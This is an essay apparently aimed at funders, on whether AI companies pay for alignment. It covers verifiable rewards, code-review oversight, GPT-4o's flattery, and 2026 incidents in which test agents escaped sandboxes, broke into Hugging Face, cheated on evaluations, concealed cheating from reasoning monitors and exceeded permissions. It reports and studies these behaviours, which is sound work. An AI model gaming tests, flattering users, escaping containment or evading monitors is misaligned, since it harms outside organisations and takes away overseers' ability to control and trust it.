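From late 2024, developers increasingly trained models on problems that needed no human judge. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As *DéjàQ* (2026) explains, a program can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run tests on code.

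"Tulu 3" gave a model 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, and penalized it if it moved too far from the original model. Half of the roughly 30,000 training questions and instructions were mathematics problems, and the rest were requests with conditions that a program could check, such as a rule about the length of the answer.

Many developers now train a model by comparing several of its attempts at the same question. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets two right. With one point for each correct answer, the average score is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones are 0.25 below. Training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the model learns nothing if all eight attempts fail, because they all get the same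 score.

The method became popular partly because of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that R1 learned to reason well from rewards for its final answers, without anyone supervising the steps.

Verifiable rewards save a lot of money. A typical training run in "Tulu 3" involved 100,000 attempts, and a person who spent five minutes marking each would need more than 8,000 hours. RLHF avoids most of this labour, but developers still have to collect some human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists avoiding that cost and raters' subjectivity among the advantages of verifiable rewards. In the "Tulu 3" experiments, using the verifiable reward alone worked better than adding a reward model's score to it.

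The smaller model in "Tulu 3" improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on a test of school mathematics, while its average on six safety tests fell from 87.2% to 85.5%. A company that tested only mathematics would have missed this small fall. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns of other side effects, including models that are less willing to decline a question and whose confidence is a poorer guide to their accuracy.

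"Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning" calls verifiable rewards the dominant approach to the later training of reasoning models. This fits Cotra's prediction well, because a test that code either passes or fails is much like the result of a game of Go. University researchers also like verifiable rewards, because they are cheap and the results are easy to measure, so commercial demand isn't the only explanation for their dominance.

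### Rubrics and confessions

Customers also want help with questions that have no single right answer, and developers have found ways to score answers to some of these automatically. In rubric-based training, experts list what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, and another language model checks each answer against the list. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might assign five points for advising the user to call an ambulance, three for asking how long the pain has lasted, and minus four for recommending a dangerous drug. An answer that only advised calling an ambulance would get five of the eight possible points.

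"The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards" describes a similar practice, where developers split a reward into parts for correctness, adequate citations and sensible refusals. Developers also use rubrics to test models. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, grades health advice using criteria written by 262 doctors.

So companies did work on health advice, Cotra's example of a fuzzy problem, by hiring doctors. This is a sensible way to build a product, but it isn't sandwiching, which deliberately leaves the experts out. A rubric extends expert judgement but doesn't replace it, since it can't penalise a mistake the doctors didn't think of unless one of its general criteria covers it.

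In December 2025, OpenAI researchers also described a version of GPT-5 trained to write a confession after its answer, reporting whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting that it had cheated did not reduce the model's reward. This is closer to what Cotra wanted, since the model may have information about its own behaviour that nobody else has. But the researchers still needed a way to judge whether a confession was true, and they presented the work as a proof of concept.

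### Code review as a product

There is clearly product demand for one kind of scalable oversight, AI code review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day for people outside the company, as well as every change at OpenAI. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz presents the reviewer as scalable oversight in practice, a way to help people check code as fast as AI can write it.

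CriticGPT wasn't good enough for this job. It saw only short pieces of code, whereas the new reviewer can search a whole project and run programs. But the two projects are connected, because Trębacz also helped create CriticGPT as a member of OpenAI's team for supervising superhuman AI. As with RLHF, people worried about future systems did the early research, so the product's success doesn't show that customers' demand for code review would have produced CriticGPT.

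The needs of a product also changed what the reviewer reports. Programmers ignore a tool that gives too many false alarms, so Trębacz and colleagues accepted that it would miss a few more bugs. They wanted each comment to maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a reviewer finds a 2% chance that some code contains a flaw that would cost the company $1,000. Checking the reviewer's warning costs $20, and a false alarm costs another $30 in lost time and trust. The warning is worth 0.02 × $1,000 − $20 − 0.98 × $30, or about −$29, to the company, which is better off if the reviewer stays silent. If the flaw would also cost other people $100,000, the warning is worth about $1,971 to society. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore tune the reviewer not to report some rare dangers that outsiders would want to know about.

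OpenAI doesn't use the same settings for all its checks. Trębacz and colleagues say the checks used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. This makes commercial pressure less of a problem, although the training checks also have to improve a model that OpenAI wants to sell.

### Approval and truth

A method can please its users without making them any more likely to be right. Some experiments are better than others at distinguishing whether users are satisfied from whether they are right.

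| Work | Evidence of approval | Evidence from known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | People became much more confident | Accuracy also rose, but by less |
| Burns and colleagues | In the ChatGPT test, people's preferences counted as the right answers | Strong models beat their supervisors on language questions |
| Khan and colleagues | Judges chose the answers of more persuasive models more often | Accuracy rose with persuasive debaters and fell with persuasive consultants |
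| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors preferred the model's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs | CriticGPT found more hidden bugs than contractors |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Over 80% of reactions to comments were positive | The reviewer found many serious bugs that people had already confirmed |

The consultants are the clearest warning, because the same change made them more convincing and their judge less accurate. Most of the published evidence on the Codex reviewer is about how programmers responded to it. They changed their code after about 53% of its comments, which suggests that many comments were useful. But they may have made some changes because they trusted the reviewer, and the figure doesn't measure how many bugs it missed. The test with confirmed bugs also leaves out any missed bugs that people never noticed.

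A company has good reason to measure whether customers like its AI code reviewer, since those who dislike it will switch it off. Once the product is selling well, the company has less reason to keep paying contractors to hide new bugs in code to test whether the reviewer finds them. Independent tests of this kind seem a better use of a donor's money than another code reviewer.

### Whether the methods will carry over

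Optimists about this research think each generation of AI can help supervise the next. The chess experiment gives them some support, because a chain of small steps worked better than one big one. McAleese and colleagues note that AI critics will keep improving while human intelligence won't, so people will need more help from them over time. Finding a mistake can also be easier than avoiding one. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught many known bugs even when it used far less computing than the model that wrote the code. If these advantages last, work on current models could remain useful even after nobody can check an answer unaided.

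Pessimists think the methods will fail once a model can mislead every available judge. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models tried to change people's minds. When people were unsure, the models persuaded them of true and false claims equally well. The models had less success with false claims when people were already confident of the truth, but only 21% of people's initial answers were confident, and almost half of those were wrong. True claims also had a smaller advantage over false ones when the persuader was an AI rather than a human, and that advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive.

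Those people heard from only one side. A second model might have helped them, but such a model is useful only if it notices deception and reports it. The Codex reviewer and the model that writes the code are the same underlying model trained for different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model has learned to get round its own checks and have found none so far, but they admit they have no clean way to measure this. When the reviewer had less computing power, its performance also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

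Both sides can accept all these results, because the researchers found the failures by checking against known answers. Without such answers, a judge whom a model has completely misled looks the same as one who has correctly learned to trust it. Researchers could study this problem now, though OpenAI can sell code review without doing so. They would train models to deceive on questions with known answers, hide those answers from everyone who designs or uses the oversight method, and measure how often the deception succeeds.

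## What AI companies did when models misbehaved

When a model misbehaves, its developer has to decide how much money and time to spend on a remedy. These decisions are good evidence of what companies will pay for, because withdrawing a product or stopping a training run loses them money or time. But most accounts of these decisions come from the companies themselves and rarely include costs.

### GPT-4o's flattery

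In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

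Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users score them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the reward and user ratings for the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training makes flattery more common.

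Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. But it did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

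OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on a Friday. By Sunday it could tell that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let bad behaviour block a release even when users liked the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week, so the company had a strong reason to act fast.

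Commercial pressure therefore helped to cause the fault and then to remove it, because the flattery was blatant. A slightly flattering model might have earned more approval from users without embarrassing OpenAI, and that approval would then have given the company a reason to keep the flattery.

### Cheating on coding tests

Models that cheat at programming are also a commercial problem. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a reasoning model in training had learned to end programs early so that some of the tests never ran. They could detect this by having another model read its reasoning. When they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

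Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, also tended to cheat, and Anthropic didn't detect this until late in training. It started building tools to watch for such behaviour. Anthropic said its next generation of models, released that May, were 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to take shortcuts on tasks that invited them.

The problem came back as Anthropic expanded its training. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In February it had discarded three days of training on its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their own private reasoning, which it tries to avoid because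 a model may learn to hide its thinking.

In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as opportunities to cheat and broken tasks, and put those environments back into use only after fixing them. The new checks weren't perfect, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

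The April freeze is some of the best evidence that a company will pay for alignment work on current models without waiting for a public scandal. Nobody outside Anthropic forced the freeze. The work fits the definition of alignment because its purpose was to change what the models tried to do. But Anthropic had both product and safety reasons for it, so a donor can't tell from the freeze how much the company would spend on a tendency that never damaged anyone's code.

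### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's Superalignment team was less closely tied to products. The company set it up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the problem 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. The team was the company's main effort on the problem, but OpenAI expected other teams to contribute.

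The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. Suppose the company had 100 units then and gave the problem 5 a year for four years. If its total later grew to 400 units, those 5 would be just over 1% of the total.

Even so, the team apparently received much less than it expected. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six unnamed people who knew the team's work. They said that the team's computing power never came close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%, so OpenAI could have meant to provide 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. A later *New Yorker* investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

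OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions, and it might have counted other teams' work towards the promise. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, so the team never reached its fourth year, when the computing power might have arrived. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had both just resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

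OpenAI moved the remaining 25 or so people to other work, and some soon left. That August, Fortune (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term safety had left, according to an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April. Those who left included Collin Burns, who had led the experiments on weak models supervising strong ones.

Commercial priorities may not fully explain the team's trouble getting chips. In November 2023, Sutskever voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble became worse after that, and that without Sutskever the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for more chips. Another source said the trouble had been there from the start.

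Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company would now put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical work for future ones. This is close to what Cotra's critics would predict, because OpenAI kept paying for safety work on current models and cut back the team whose results it might not need for years. The change supports Cotra's view less strongly, since the Superalignment team did practical experiments on existing models and still couldn't get enough chips.

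### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough for the models it was building. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor ("Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development").

The change fits the economic account of races. Anthropic can reasonably argue that the world gains little if the more careful company stops and a less careful one takes the lead. But the original promise was supposed to hold in that situation, and if it applies only to a company well ahead of its rivals, it may never apply in a close race.

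Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, many of which it says will need large efforts across the company. Outsiders can check whether it meets them, which gives it some reason to try, but missing a goal hurts the company less than halting development would.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents running on these models escaped the isolated systems meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were mainly trying to cheat on their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without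 permission.

An OpenAI team had noticed agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who dealt with a related outage on July 5 didn't know how significant this was, so they repaired the system and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day.

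OpenAI ran the tests without some of the safeguards it already used elsewhere. It left out the extra instructions and software controls that ChatGPT normally runs with. When it later recreated the conditions, it found that these could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. OpenAI also had programs that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble. It had used earlier versions of them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

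OpenAI had a legitimate reason to remove some of the controls, since it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. This doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the tests. The company had put its protections where customers would use the models and where it expected the most danger, but the agents did their damage elsewhere.

OpenAI's response disrupted its own model development. It stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then allowed each kind of work to resume separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until August 28. OpenAI did this partly because of the break-in and partly because it had found signs that Astra, a model it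 was about to release, might be dangerously good at hacking.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading company publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. But work on products for customers continued. Outside experts cited by Fortune (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the break-in, excluding staff time and the cost of delay.

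The new monitoring may cost far more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If a company spent a hypothetical $1 billion a year running those models, monitoring would add about $200 million, more than half of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. But most of that money would pay for applying a known method repeatedly, so it wouldn't add $200 million to alignment research.

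OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It began training models to stop and report when a task seemed impossible, to distrust instructions from other agents and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks. It had made a similar change earlier, after incidents with a model designed for long tasks. OpenAI stopped using that model internally and turned the failures into new tests. It found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in use.

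The new training seemed to help Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test that gave models the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and a chance to attack the system around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had played a smaller part in the break-in, tried to attack in 56% of cases when run without its usual protections, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test around a failure it had just spent weeks studying, so Astra's score is weak evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

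### Anthropic searches its records

Anthropic found similar incidents only when it looked for them. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the company began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The earliest incident Anthropic initially reported happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

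On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside company had built the tests and accidentally left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records but missed some it should have included. In August its staff found a fourth case, from January, while preparing records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

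Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had been told that their surroundings were simulated. It later concluded that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and too willing to do harm to finish a task. The diagnosis affects how a company spends its money, because if it blames the model rather than a badly configured test, it has to change how it trains models instead of just fixing the configuration.

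Anthropic paused hacking tests by outside partners, briefly paused its own, and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It built programs that block models' attempts to escape tests, and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. In a simulation of the worst incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain some of the improvement in how models weigh evidence, but it couldn't find a single cause of the original problem.

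Anthropic's largest known transfer of staff began in early April, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their targets and could return to normal work by early summer, before Anthropic knew about any of the incidents.

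If each engineer costs $500,000 a year (another invented figure), three months of work by 150 of them costs nearly $19 million, not counting the delayed features. So Anthropic was willing to give up a lot of product development to prevent a danger it could foresee. But it was worried that attackers would steal or misuse its models and that its own agents had become hard to monitor. None of the three areas it named was alignment research. It also overlooked its outside testers, where the unauthorised access took place.

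### Another pause in September

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses in software that OpenAI relied on, and the company fixed them before it resumed training on October 1.

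Later that month, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests. This is discouraging because the original Astra had a perfect score on the July scenario, and it suggests that alignment training for one model may not be enough for its successor. It is also a clear case of a company holding back a product, at least for a while, because of an alignment problem that customers hadn't yet seen.

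OpenAI wrote in September that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before more of its staff could use it, and that it would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't make safe enough. As with Superalignment, the company decides what counts as safe enough, but this time it had already paused twice by September.

### How quickly companies noticed

These events don't easily fit the simplest model of a race, in which a company never slows down while its rivals continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI paused in August, while Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A delay could deter investors who want growth, but another break-in could deter them even more, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to pause.

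Anthropic also distinguished slowing its own work when safety required it from slowing the whole industry. It said the world would benefit from a way for companies to coordinate their pace and check on one another. Pauses of two weeks and 11 days may be about the longest a company will accept without knowing what its rivals will do.

The companies reacted quickly once they understood each problem, but they took much longer to notice problems that didn't affect customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another example, in which filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

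| Failure | Who was in a position to notice | Time before the main response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Hundreds of millions of users | 3 days after the full release |
| OpenAI agents' unauthorised internet access | Staff watching internal systems | 54 days after the first access |
| Claude's unauthorised access in January 2026 | Staff reading test records | About 7 months |
| Missing filters on contractors' chats | Staff checking the filters | About 11 months |

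Four public cases can't establish a general rule, and hidden faults take longer to find in any case. But these cases are consistent with the earlier point that customers can't punish companies for faults they don't see.

A company may also value prevention more after an incident than before one. If it sees a 1% chance each year that its agents will cause a break-in costing it $500 million, it would pay up to $5 million a year to remove the risk. If a real break-in then convinces it that the chance is 20%, it would pay up to $100 million a year, although the risk may have been 20% all along. OpenAI's largest spending followed this pattern. A small research group may be able to provide convincing evidence of a danger before anyone is hurt, which could lead a company to spend its own money on prevention sooner.

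### Containment and alignment

Much of the new money went to stopping models from doing damage, whatever they were trying to do. OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and monitored them more closely, and Anthropic did much the same. This was sensible, because properly isolating the tests would have prevented Anthropic's incidents even with badly aligned models. Such measures also give researchers time to work on the models themselves. But a donor assessing whether alignment research is neglected shouldn't count a company's whole safety response as alignment spending.

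Monitoring may also depend on alignment more than it seems to. Anthropic tested some new programs that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the worst of its incidents because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. The company's programs for blocking actions as they happened did catch such behaviour reliably, so the weakness was in one kind of monitoring. Still, it is a reason not to assume that closer monitoring can replace better training.

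Both companies also funded alignment work. Anthropic's month-long freeze and OpenAI's new training tasks were attempts to change how models behave, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies pay only for containment. But neither company has published how it divided its spending between alignment and containment. The alignment work they described was mostly about cheating and exceeding permissions, which had just caused them trouble. A company has less reason to investigate a kind of misalignment that hasn't yet caused an incident.

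Outside reviewers kept finding problems after the companies had responded. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) carries a Reuters report that METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its product safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.
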